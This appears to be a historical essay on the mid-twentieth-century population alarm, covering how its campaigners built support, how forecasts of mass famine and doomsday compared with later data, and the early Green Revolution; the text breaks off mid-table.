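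The population movement had little money at first. According to *The Population Movement Flourishes*, a National Research Council committee in the 1950s spent only about $35,000 a year of Rockefeller Foundation money on research into reproduction. Planned Parenthood and the Sunnen Foundation each gave somewhat more, but Sunnen paid only for improving and testing spermicides in Puerto Rico. The government stayed out of the field. In an oral history at Columbia University, the medical philanthropist Mary Lasker recalled that the National Institutes of Health had long feared that Catholics in Congress would cut its budget if it got involved. Dean Rusk, a former president of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked the heads of private foundations to fund contraceptive research.

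Foundation money had its largest effect on demography. *Building the Population Bomb* (Merchant, 2021) describes how American organisations recruited graduate students from poor countries and paid for their degrees in the United States, on the understanding that they would go home and argue for population control. The same organisations paid American demographers to run field studies in Africa, Asia and Latin America. These studies promoted small families and new contraceptives, and measured what demographers called "unmet need" for family planning. Governments and agencies then used the results to justify starting or expanding family planning programmes.

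Here, unlike with Moore's pamphlet, one group passed real data to another. But most of the research was about how to lower birth rates, not whether lowering them would make a poor country richer. On that question, Merchant and Grace argue, demographers persuaded heads of state using one simulation, the Coale and Hoover model of India. If so, a dozen governments with the same policy had not made a dozen separate assessments.

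Merchant concludes that money, more than science, held the population movement together, because donors could influence which research was done and who heard about the results. Their influence does not make the results false, but Rockefeller was worried about population before he paid for the research, so his funding is not evidence that the research convinced him.

The National Academy of Sciences report of 1963 fits the same pattern. The Council also paid for part of it, and the academy convened the panel in the autumn of 1962 to "review and summarize the findings of others". Such reviews are useful, but anyone who counted this one as new evidence alongside the studies it summarised was counting those studies twice.

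### The Nobel laureates' declaration

That same autumn, Planned Parenthood was collecting signatures from American Nobel prizewinners for *The Population Crisis vs. Peace and Progress* (1963). The printed version is undated, but the papers of one signatory, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, let us date it quite closely.

Cass Canfield, a New York publisher and a leading figure in Planned Parenthood, organised a petition described as a statement by American winners of the Nobel prize. He sent it to Lederberg on 3 October 1962 (*Letter from Cass Canfield to Joshua Lederberg*, 1962), and Lederberg replied two days later. On 17 October Canfield telegraphed that he had broadened the list to include business and industry leaders. He said that fifteen laureates and as many top executives had agreed to sign, and that he hoped Lederberg would "still" consent. By 19 November, when Canfield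 wrote again, the document had become a joint declaration by laureates and business leaders on "population pressure vs. international development".

The declaration reached the public in the spring of 1963. On 22 March, Best (1963), Planned Parenthood's director of information, sent Lederberg a proof of the declaration, which Lederberg had signed "last October", and told him that it would soon appear in *Scientific American*, *Harper's*, *Christian Century* and the *Saturday Review*. The declaration therefore dates from October and November 1962, and the advertisement from 1963.

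Nineteen laureates signed. Sorted by prize, they were:

| Prize | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Physiology or medicine | 9 | Doisy, Erlanger, Kendall, Lederberg, Muller, Richards, Waksman, Weller, Whipple |
| Physics | 6 | Bardeen, Bloch, Glaser, Kusch, Purcell, Shockley |
| Chemistry | 4 | Giauque, Northrop, Stanley, Urey |

None of the Nobel laureates was a demographer or an agricultural economist. This was almost inevitable, because there is no Nobel prize for demography or farming, and the economics prize did not exist until 1969. Selman Waksman, who had spent his career studying soil microbes, came closest to agriculture. Wendell Stanley had crystallised a virus that attacks tobacco plants. Thomas Weller headed a department of tropical public health at Harvard, so he knew firsthand why death rates in poor countries were falling. William Shockley, who presented the declaration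 to a Planned Parenthood conference with the biochemist Edward Kendall, had won his prize for work on the transistor.

The 27 business endorsers probably knew more about the grain trade than the laureates did. They included Harry Bullis of the flour company General Mills and F. Peavey Heffelfinger, whose family firm dealt in grain. They also included Hugh Moore, Canfield himself, William Draper and Lammot du Pont Copeland, who were hardly outside judges. Planned Parenthood's letterhead from March 1963 lists Draper and Copeland as vice-chairmen.

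In *The Population Crisis vs. Peace and Progress*, the signatories asked the United States to help countries that requested it with "voluntary population control", called for more research on contraception, and urged the United Nations to take the lead. The text contains no forecast of famine. To describe the danger, they relied on a warning by Eugene Black, as president of the World Bank, that population growth could wipe out the gains from development in Asia and the Middle East. Black's name is also on the March 1963 letterhead.

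The laureates in medicine were qualified to say that better contraceptives were possible and worth paying for. The printed text gives Black's opinion on whether population growth would cancel out economic growth, and the nineteen laureates could add only their fame to it. The declaration is evidence of what famous scientists were willing to support in 1962, but it isn't evidence that nineteen experts had examined the food supply.

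Later appeals worked in much the same way. In 1966 Edward Tatum, who had shared the 1958 Nobel Prize in medicine with Lederberg, drafted a letter asking the Pope to change the Catholic teaching on birth control. The signatories warned that unchecked reproduction threatened humanity more than disease did. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Five Professors Sign Letter Asking New Papal Policy on Birth Control* (1966), they included 21 Nobel prizewinners. When the Pope upheld the ban in 1968, Ehrlich and a Catholic colleague at Stanford, John Thomas, wrote a protest. The Pillar reports that more than 2,600 biologists signed it in under five weeks, including 26 members of the National Academy of Sciences. The speed shows how common the view already was among biologists, and it's unlikely that many of them worked through the evidence before signing.

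A signer could still disagree with the movement's leaders. In an undated memo, Lederberg accepted an invitation to join the Population Crisis Committee, a lobbying group, but complained that the ecologist Garrett Hardin's rhetoric was doing harm. He did not want the movement to advocate "democratically unacceptable means".

### Selling *The Population Bomb*

Ehrlich first reached the public through his students at Stanford, who told their parents about him. Alumni groups invited him to speak, and local radio stations put him on the air. David Brower, executive director of the Sierra Club, a large conservation organisation, then asked him to write a book quickly, hoping to influence the 1968 presidential election. The Ehrlichs drafted it in about three weeks from Paul's lecture notes. They wanted to call it *Population, Resources, and Environment*, but Brower and the publisher thought that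 too ponderous and asked Moore if they could use his title.

Nobody in that process had the job of checking the forecast. Brower wanted "a first-rate battle tract", and an alumni audience could not tell whether the harvest figures were representative. But the book contained more figures and reasoning than Moore's pamphlet or the laureates' advertisement, so a careful reader could have disputed it.

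No major newspaper reviewed *The Population Bomb* for four months, and the *New York Times* gave it one paragraph almost a year after publication. But overpopulation was already getting attention. The BBC had broadcast a television series called *The Population Problem* in 1967. *Demanding stories* recounts that a Professor Fremlin predicted in the series that people would one day live underground and eat minute floating plants.

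Ehrlich's alarm spread mainly through television. Johnny Carson invited him onto the *Tonight Show* in February 1970, despite disliking professors as guests because he expected them to be dull. Thousands of letters came in, and Ehrlich's book rose quickly up the best-seller lists. Carson had him back in April, just before the first Earth Day. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* reporter, Robert Reinhold, who had already described Ehrlich in 1969 as one of a new breed of scientists willing to crusade in public.

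Broadcasts tended to leave out the qualifications in the book's later chapters. Ehrlich told CBS News in 1970 that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", by which he meant that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. Viewers who had not read the book heard a scientist give a date but few of his reasons. Sales and letters show that the message reached a very large audience, but they are a poor guide to how many people believed it.

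People who wanted to act on the alarm could join Zero Population Growth, which Ehrlich helped found in 1968. Zero Population Growth (1970) wrote to Lederberg the day after Earth Day that it aimed for a stable population, first in the United States and then in the rest of the world, and that Americans had to set "a credible example". The group soon had chapters in many cities. Kingsley Davis, Ehrlich's main ally among demographers, joined its board.

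### From campaigners to governments

For the most part, governments began to act on population before the book could have frightened the public into demanding it. In 1959 a committee on foreign aid under Draper, whom Moore had lobbied on the subject, advised President Eisenhower to help other countries with population programmes, and Eisenhower refused. In 1962, Lasker recalled in Columbia University's oral history, she and her colleagues sent heads of state a pamphlet called *Does Over-Population Mean Poverty?* with a personal letter. In July 1963 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee adopted an amendment by Senator Fulbright to pay for research and technical help on population abroad. Canfield (1963) wrote to supporters that many of them had long worked for this.

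The amendment closely matched what the laureates had asked for a few months earlier, though the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it. Merchant plausibly explains how scientists' support helped. Birth control was a religious dispute in the United States, and politicians avoided it. Once natural scientists and demographers together presented population growth as a technical problem, a senator could vote for family planning without appearing to take sides against the Catholic Church. A famous scientist's support was useful for this even if the scientist knew nothing about food production.

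Senator Ernest Gruening of Alaska held long hearings on overpopulation from 1965, and supporters of his bill invited American laureates in science to testify. Lesser-known people also testified. The U.S. Senate's record, *Population Crisis* (1966), lists a retired professor of soil science and a speaker from a Planned Parenthood league in Virginia among the witnesses for a single day. By then President Johnson was tying wheat for India to family planning.

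Rockefeller, meanwhile, gathered signatures from heads of government for a *Statement on Population by World Leaders*, which the United Nations made public in 1966 and 1967. The leaders said that humanity had taken until the middle of the nineteenth century to reach one billion, less than a hundred years to add the second and thirty to add the third, and that at the current rate there would be nearly seven billion people by 2000. This was sound arithmetic from published population counts, and anyone could check it. The leaders also called the growth a threat to the world, a judgment that the counts could not settle.

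Robert McNamara became president of the World Bank in April 1968, a month before *The Population Bomb* came out. He raised population growth in his first address to the bank's governors that September, when the newspapers had barely noticed the book. In 1969, at the University of Notre Dame, he called population growth the greatest single obstacle to progress in poor countries. Black had made the same economic argument at the bank in 1961, and Coale and Hoover had modelled it in 1958. McNamara's concern therefore probably came from development economists and demographers, and hardly at all from Ehrlich. He later welcomed India's sterilisation campaign with the words "at long last".

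### Where the historians disagree

Historians accept most of this chronology but disagree about what drove the alarm. Robertson, in *The Malthusian Moment*, emphasizes ideas: Vogt, Osborn and Ehrlich applied ecological models to human beings, and the Second World War had made resources look like a cause of conflict. Linnér, in *The Return of Malthus*, also starts with the postwar fear of scarcity, and counts the food scientist Georg Borgström among the alarm's founders. Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), emphasizes an international network of activists, foundation officers and officials who were confident they knew what was best for other people's families. Paul Sabin's *The Bet* (2013) is about Ehrlich's later quarrel with the economist Julian Simon, and treats the alarm as part of the growing division between environmentalists and their opponents in American politics.

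Merchant thinks that Robertson overlooks the tension between natural scientists and demographers, and that Connelly merges them into one population science. In a single network, a conclusion can spread from person to person without anyone testing it. But if Merchant is right, the two groups each had their own reasons for supporting the same programmes, so copying explains less of their agreement.

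She does describe a consensus, in the 1950s and 1960s, that population growth in poor countries was one of humanity's most pressing problems and that family planning could solve it. That consensus broke down between the late 1960s and the United Nations population conference of 1974, the same period in which *The Population Bomb* reached its largest audience. Ehrlich and his allies came to think family planning was too slow, while Latin American social scientists blamed poverty on the world economy.

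## How did the predictions turn out?

Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s failed by a wide margin. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists the famines since 1870 that killed an estimated 100,000 people or more. It counts excess deaths (those above the number expected without the famine), including deaths from diseases that hunger makes worse. The totals below from 1970 onwards come from this list, with each famine's deaths spread evenly over its years. The 1960s figure comes from Our World in Data's *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*.

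| Period | Famine deaths (millions) | Deadliest famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | more than 10 | China, Biafra |
| 1970s | 3.8 | Bangladesh, Cambodia |
| 1980s | 1.6 | Ethiopia, Mozambique |
| 1990s | 0.9 | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | 0.5 | Congo, Darfur |
| 2010s | 1.1 | Nigeria, Somalia |
| 2020–23 | 1.1 | Central African Republic, Tigray |

"Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, which is more than fifty times the toll of the 1970s.

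The worst famine in history had just ended when the alarm began. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farming and rapidly industrialise China, and killed an estimated 15 to 36 million people from 1958 to 1962. The Chinese government denied the famine, some Western observers believed the denial, and nobody could estimate the deaths properly until China released population data in the early 1980s. When Ehrlich and the Paddocks predicted that mass famine would return, they therefore did not know how recently it had occurred.

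### The famines of the 1970s

The 1974 famine in Bangladesh came closest to what the alarmists had described. The country was poor, crowded and dependent on imported grain. The World Peace Foundation estimates that 1.5 million people died, while the government counted 26,000. The foundation attributes the famine to floods, the aftermath of the 1971 war and an American cut-off of food aid. The United States withheld the aid because Bangladesh was selling jute to Cuba. The economist Amartya Sen found in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974 than in the years on either side. The floods had put farm labourers out of work just as the price of rice soared, so they could not buy the food that was available.

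Politics played an even larger part elsewhere. The Khmer Rouge's forced collectivisation and deliberate starvation killed 1.2 million Cambodians. Indonesia's war in East Timor killed about 100,000 people, and the last year of Nigeria's blockade of Biafra also fell in that decade. These three account for nearly half the deaths. Drought contributed to 200,000 deaths in Ethiopia and about 100,000 among the nomads of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Floods in the Chinese province of Henan led to 230,000 deaths. Rapid population growth may have made some of these places more vulnerable, but it does not explain the starvation in Cambodia.

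These numbers are rough. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes a remarkable shortage of studies of famine deaths between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa. The list also leaves out disputed cases. The government of the Indian state of Maharashtra responded to a drought in 1972–73 by employing as many as five million people on public works. The economist Jean Drèze concluded that this averted a famine, while the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna calculated 130,000 excess deaths from the same poor records. Our World in Data (2017) included the higher figure in an earlier count but left out the Bihar famine of 1966–67, for which it found no credible estimate. Errors of this size could change the decade's total substantially, but they could not bring it to 200 million deaths.

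Famine deaths have fallen steeply over the long term. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed fewer than 9 million people between 1970 and 2022, compared with about 130 million in the hundred years before. However, the foundation's *History & Future of Famine* describes a return of mass starvation over the past ten years, almost always triggered by war.

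### Death rates, diets and prices

The crude death rate provides a way to check Ehrlich's forecast without defining famine. His forecast implied that the rate would rise by about five per 1,000. Instead, it fell from about 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to about 10 in the late 1980s, and it is now below 8, after a brief rise during the Covid pandemic. A crude death rate can fall simply because a population has many young people, but life expectancy, which is not affected by a population's age structure, also rose, from about 56 years in 1970 to about 73 in 2024.

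Diets also improved. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that the food available to the average person rose from about 2,200 kilocalories a day in 1961 to nearly 3,000 in the early 2020s. World food production grew faster than population in every decade from the 1960s, and *Has the world survived the population bomb?* (2023), an update by the economist David Lam, found that this continued after 2011. The major exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where food production per person fell during the 1970s and early 1980s. A warning limited to Africa would have been partly right, but the alarmists' main example was India.

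Averages can also hide hunger. Around 1970, about a third of people in poor countries were undernourished by the FAO's measure, meaning they regularly got too few calories for a normal, active life. In 2024 the FAO's figure for the whole world was 8.2%, or about 673 million people. Many more, about 2.6 billion, could not afford a healthy diet that year. That is more than the two billion people Ehrlich described as badly fed in 1968, though the definitions differ and the world's population has more than doubled.

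Hunger fell even where populations grew quickly. Our World in Data's *Does population growth lead to hunger and famine?* (2018) compared countries' population growth with their scores on an index of hunger that includes child deaths and stunted growth. Countries with faster-growing populations were hungrier, but between 1992 and 2017 they also improved more, though they had more room to improve. Hunger got worse only in Iraq, but the comparison left out Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo for lack of data. It still shows that rapid population growth doesn't necessarily make hunger worse.

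Food prices are the pessimists' best evidence. The FAO's inflation-adjusted food price index jumped in 1973 and 1974, when bad harvests and large Soviet purchases depleted the world's grain stores. Readers of the Paddocks' *Famine 1975!* might well have thought its prediction was coming true. By 2000, prices had fallen by about half. They rose again in 2008 and 2011, and in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, they returned to about their 1974 level. Food has therefore not become steadily cheaper, although people have become richer and can buy more of it.

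The official forecasts did better than the best-sellers. The President's Science Advisory Committee had said that poor countries needed to raise food production by 4% a year for twenty years. That was a hard target, but these countries came close to it. According to the FAO, their farm output grew by about 3.5% a year from 1969 to 1999.

### India and Britain

Ehrlich also made narrower claims about India. He called it a fantasy that the country could feed itself by 1971, and he was nearly right about the date. India still imported about two million tons of grain that year, down from ten million in 1966, and in 1972 it exported slightly more than it imported. After a drought it became a net importer again, and it bought more than seven million tons in 1975.

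Forecasts for the next year or two held up reasonably well, but those that depended on the same conditions lasting ten years did not. Louis Bean, whom Ehrlich had quoted, expected Indian grain harvests of 88 to 96 million tons for two or three years. The harvests from 1967–68 onwards were about 95, 94, 99 and 108 million tons, exceeding his range from the third year. Ehrlich thought India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. The population had grown by roughly 180 million by then and by 200 million soon afterwards, without a famine on anything like the scale he expected.

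Some of Ehrlich's claims about rich countries were more extreme. In a 1971 speech that *Population decline* quotes, he predicted that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of "impoverished islands" with some 70 million hungry inhabitants. The country had about 59 million people in 2000, and they were much richer than in 1971.

### Did the population forecasts do better?

The population forecasts were remarkably accurate. The United Nations published its first detailed projections for the year 2000 in the late 1950s and revised them several times. Its demographers estimated future births and deaths for each region and produced low, medium and high versions, which differed mainly in how quickly birth rates fell. They also calculated what would happen if birth rates did not fall. The UN now estimates that the population in 2000 was about 6.17 billion.

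| UN projection | Population in 2000 (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1957, medium | 6.28 | +2% |
| 1963, low | 5.45 | −12% |
| 1963, medium | 6.13 | −1% |
| 1963, high | 6.99 | +13% |
| 1963, birth rates unchanged | 7.52 | +22% |
| 1968, medium | 6.49 | +5% |

The 1963 medium projection's world total was accurate partly by luck. The projection gave Latin America 638 million people in 2000, when it had about 525 million, and gave East Asia about 200 million too few, but these errors largely cancelled out. The demographers had also assumed that birth rates in poor countries would fall, when they had little evidence that this was happening. This good guess explains most of the difference between their medium figure and the 7.52 billion.

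In an interview for *Population Equation* (Dahl, 2005), John Bongaarts of the Population Council said that population growth had turned out "not as rapid as people thought it would be". Growth was slower than predicted by people who extended the 1960s rate, such as the heads of government who warned of nearly seven billion by 2000, but it was not slower than the UN's medium projection.

The world's population grew as the alarmists feared, but they were wrong that this would leave less food for each person. The UN's figures in 1966 predicted the population of 2000 to within 1%, but a reader could have accepted them and still expected hundreds of millions to starve, because population projections could not show how much food each person would have.

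More recent projections have erred in both directions. In 2005 the UN expected 9.1 billion people in 2050, and it now expects about 9.7 billion. O'Sullivan argues in *Demographic Delusions* (2023) that growth is outrunning most projections, including several that assume a faster slowdown than the UN does. But in 2024 the UN lowered its estimate of peak population to about 10.3 billion, in the 2080s.

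### Ehrlich's defence

Paul Ehrlich never accepted that *The Population Bomb* had been wrong in any way that mattered. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) called the book's basic message more important than ever and said its worst flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic about the future". Some of their arguments are much better than others.

They complained that critics had treated the book's scenarios as predictions. They called the scenarios a tactical error and conceded that the timing was badly off, because they had underestimated the world's resilience. The complaint is fair with regard to the scenarios, but the book's disclaimer does not cover its prologue or the later statement that massive famines would come by the early 1980s if the pessimists were right.

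Later editions of the book moved the forecast's date into the 1980s (Cambridge Blog, 2017). The forecast was still wrong, because famines killed about 5.4 million people in the 1970s and 1980s combined.

A stronger argument concerns hunger outside famines. The Ehrlichs estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. Most deaths from poor nutrition happen quietly, in families that are always short of food, and a list of famines misses them. Whether the number is right depends on which deaths one counts:

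- Deaths that doctors put down directly to a lack of calories or protein are fairly rare. Our World in Data gives almost half a million a year in the 1990s and about 300,000 more recently. Half a million a year for forty years makes 20 million.
- Far more children die of measles, diarrhoea or pneumonia that they would have survived if they had been better fed. Robert Black and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2013 that undernutrition contributed to about 45% of all deaths under the age of five. Roughly 500 million young children died between 1968 and 2008. If the same share applied throughout, undernutrition contributed to about 225 million of those deaths.

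The Ehrlichs' figure is therefore quite plausible on the broad definition, but it does not vindicate the forecast, which covered one decade rather than four. More importantly, Ehrlich forecast an increase in deaths. The book put deaths from starvation in 1968 at 3.5 million a year or more, which adds up to at least 140 million over forty years even without an increase. On the broad definition, the annual toll fell by more than half over the period, because child deaths did. Ehrlich had predicted a new disaster, but hunger on this scale was a long-standing disaster that was shrinking.

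The Ehrlichs also admitted some mistakes. They told Publishers Weekly that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, had succeeded better than they expected. They added that falling birth rates, which the book had called for, had helped to prevent famines. If people acted on the warning, the book deserves some credit for preventing the famines it predicted. How much credit depends on why harvests rose and births fell, and whether the book contributed to either.

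Finally, they argued that critics were looking at the wrong things. A growing population could be well fed for decades while it wore out soils, emptied aquifers and drove other species to extinction. Stan Becker, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar argument in reply to David Lam's 2011 presidential address to American demographers, "How the World Survived the Population Bomb", which listed improvements in food, poverty, schooling and health since 1960. In *Rapid population growth continues and food production may decline with global warming*, Becker answered that the world had not survived it, and that Lam had looked almost only at human beings and spent 1.4 of 28 pages on the future. This is a serious objection to the claim that population growth did no harm, but it does not defend a forecast about people starving to death in the 1970s, which can only be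 judged by how many people starved.

### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich's best-known defeat was in a bet about raw material prices. Julian Simon, an economist then at the University of Illinois, believed that more people would produce more ideas, which would make raw materials cheaper in the long run. Ehrlich had once said that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. In 1980 Simon challenged him in print to a more practical bet. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by then.

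Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980, for a total of $1,000. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the metals were worth more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's side would. Simon took the larger risk, because his possible loss had no limit, while Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000.

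All five prices fell in real terms. Chromium went from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound while American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so its real price fell by 40%. Tin went from $8.72 to $3.88, a real fall of 72%. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. The cheque was in 1990 dollars and was worth about $365 in 1980 money, so the basket's real loss was a little over a third. People sometimes put the loss at more than half because they don't adjust the cheque for inflation.

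The world gained more than 800 million people in those ten years, so the result disproves the simple theory that population growth makes metals more expensive within a decade. It is much weaker evidence about who was right in general, because metal prices also depend on recessions, wars and cartels. Karpf, who is critical of both men, points out that the prices were at a peak in 1980. The price of tin also fell partly because an international agreement that had propped it up collapsed in 1985.

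In "Luck or skill?" (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 to test how much the starting year mattered. Simon would have won 38.4% of the time, and 1980–1990 was one of the worst periods for Ehrlich in the century. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. These results count against treating the bet as proof of Simon's theory, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because neighbouring ten-year periods share nine of their ten years and a century of prices contains only about eleven separate decades.

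The choice of measure matters too. The economist Mark Perry found a clear downward trend in a broader index of commodity prices between 1934 and 2013. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy prefer to measure how long someone has to work to buy a pound of metal. Wages have generally risen faster than consumer prices, so a metal can become more expensive relative to other goods and still take less work to buy. Simon does much better by that measure.

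Simon offered to bet again, and Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed fifteen trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including global temperature, carbon dioxide, cropland per person, tropical forest and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused, saying it was as if he had offered to bet on the performances at the next Olympics and they wanted to bet on the state of the track. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen, according to a later appraisal by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak.

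Simon's refusal was reasonable for some items, such as farmland per person, which can shrink without leaving anyone worse off because each field yields more. It was evasive for others, such as deaths from AIDS, which are a direct measure of human welfare. Simon also lost a smaller bet. In 1996 he wagered that timber would become cheaper over the next five years, and he paid up early, in 1997, because the price was clearly rising.

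### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The strangest dated prediction of the period expired only a few weeks ago. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

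Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t gets closer to 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and the population goes to infinity. Von Foerster and his co-authors gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date was also von Foerster's birthday, so they were at least partly joking.

This growth is faster than Malthus's, in which the doublings come at regular intervals and the population never becomes infinite. On von Foerster's curve, the population doubles roughly every time the remaining years halve. It doubles once between 67 and 33 years before doomsday, again by 17 years before, and again by 8 years before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time before doomsday. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that because people cooperate, a larger population is better at overcoming the obstacles to its own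 growth, and so the growth rate rises with the number of people. They rejected the fear of famine for the same reason. They expected our descendants to be "squeezed to death" rather than to starve, as DeGeurin (2026) recounts in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

The curve described the past quite well, and for a while after 1960 each new billion went on arriving sooner than the last. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* dates the fourth to about 15 years after the third, and the fifth to 13 years after that. The totals therefore seemed to follow the curve for a surprisingly long time:

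| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | 0.9% |

Until the mid-1990s the world's population was larger than the equation predicted, so the totals alone made the equation look too cautious. The growth rate showed the error much earlier. The equation requires the rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked in the 1960s and was far below the required value by 1990. Because birth rates were falling, growth no longer sped up as the population got larger. Since 1987 each extra billion has taken about twelve years. The world had about 8.3 billion people on the predicted date.

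### *The Limits to Growth*

One famous forecast from the period has not yet been proved right or wrong. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it after building World3, a computer model of the world, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. World3 linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources such as metals and oil. They ran it many times with different assumptions.

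In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how people behaved, growth continued into the twenty-first century and then collapsed. As the best ores and oilfields ran out, industry had to spend more of its capital on extracting what was left and had less for replacing factories, so industrial output fell. Farming declined too, because it depended on industry for fertiliser and machinery. The death rate rose and the population shrank. Eberstadt, in *Doom and Demography*, describes the book as "a computer-model apocalypse of overpopulation", but in this run a shortage of resources caused the collapse.

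The Limits to Growth concluded that, if trends did not change, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072. The authors said that the graphs showed general patterns of behaviour, not exact dates. One table calculated how long the reserves known in 1972 would last if consumption grew steadily, which gave 1981 for gold and 1992 for oil. Critics often cite these dates as predictions, but the authors did not expect reserves to stay the same. The table also showed that five times the known reserves would last 29 years for gold, 48 for copper and 50 for oil. Those dates have passed too, and companies still extract all three. Companies look for new reserves when the old ones run low, and consumption grew more slowly than the table assumed.

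Economists and modellers objected to World3 from the start. *Models of Doom* (1973), by researchers at the University of Sussex, showed that modest but continuing improvements in technology and resource discovery could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The *Limits to Growth* team replied that improvements cannot continue for ever on a finite planet. The dispute was about whether invention keeps pace with growth, and World3 could not settle it because the modellers had to assume an answer when they built the model.

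Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that thirty years of data followed the model's standard run fairly closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four runs of an updated World3, and two fitted best. In one, the world has twice the resources and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, technical progress is very rapid, and output declines but there is no collapse. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to match the data as closely as possible. Their version still collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later than in the original.

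These results are weaker support than they seem. Almost every run shows growth until about 2020, so fifty years of growth fits almost all of them. Von Foerster's curve also fitted the data for decades. Adjusting the parameters improves the fit to the past without testing the assumptions that produce the collapse, and a predicted peak that moves later whenever new data arrive is hard to refute. Turner read the original standard run as predicting that industrial output per person would begin to fall in about 2015, and it did not.

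The model has not failed outright either, because its forecast covers a century and only a little over half of that has passed. The recalibrated version by Nebel and colleagues is easier to test because it predicts the downturn within about a decade. If world industrial output is still rising in the late 2030s, that version will have been wrong.

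## Did the Green Revolution prevent mass famine?

The Green Revolution, which brought new varieties of wheat and rice to poor countries from the mid-1960s, raised harvests a great deal, but the best estimates suggest that even without it, hundreds of millions of people would not have starved in the 1970s. It is still the usual explanation for why the famines Ehrlich predicted never came. On this account, the forecasters reasoned well from what they knew, and plant breeders prevented the famines just in time. Admirers of Norman Borlaug, the American wheat breeder who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, often say that he saved a billion lives.

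### How the new crops worked

Traditional wheat and rice are tall, which limits how much fertiliser a farmer can use. Extra nitrogen makes the heads heavier and the stems longer, until the plants topple in wind or rain. Heads lying on wet ground rot, so the farmer may lose more grain than the fertiliser added. Breeders solved this by crossing tall varieties with short ones that had stiff straw. The resulting plants, called semi-dwarfs, stay upright under heavy heads.

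Short plants also turn more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves, as *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) explains. Grain made up about 30% of the above-ground weight of a traditional tall rice plant, and about 50% of a semi-dwarf's. If a field produces ten tonnes of above-ground plant matter with either type, the semi-dwarf yields five tonnes of grain instead of three.

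Many older varieties flower only when the days reach a certain length, so a variety bred at one latitude may fail at another. Borlaug solved this problem partly by accident. To save time, he grew two generations of wheat a year in Mexico, one on the hot northwestern coast in winter and one in the central highlands in summer, and kept only the plants that did well in both places. Their descendants flowered regardless of day length, so they could grow in India and Pakistan. The new rice also ripened faster than most traditional rice, which left time for another crop in the same year.

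Both crops needed a reliable supply of water. Fertiliser is of little use to a plant short of water, and short rice drowns in a deep flood. Farmers with irrigation therefore took up the new seeds first, and those who depended on rain gained much less. Wheat yields in three of the early countries, in tonnes per hectare, show how large the gains were:

| Country | Before | Some years later | 2000 |
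|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.75 (mid-1940s) | about 2.5 (mid-1960s) | 4.9 |
| India | 0.91 (1964–65) | 1.38 (1971–72) | 2.8 |
| Pakistan | 0.86 (1964–65) | 1.17 (1969–70) | 2.5 |

Seeds don't account for all of the rise in crop yields, since farmers were also adding wells and fertiliser. *The Role of Vegetable Genetic Resources in Nutrition Security and Vegetable Breeding* reports that yields across all developing countries rose between 1960 and 2000 by 208% for wheat, 157% for maize and 109% for rice, but by only 36% for cassava, a root crop that many Africans rely on.

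### What a reader could have known in May 1968

The work had been going on for 25 years when *The Population Bomb* appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | The Rockefeller Foundation starts a farm research programme in Mexico, which Borlaug joins the next year |
| 1948 | The programme releases its first wheat that resists rust, a fungal disease |
| 1953 | Its breeders begin using short-stemmed wheat descended from a Japanese variety |
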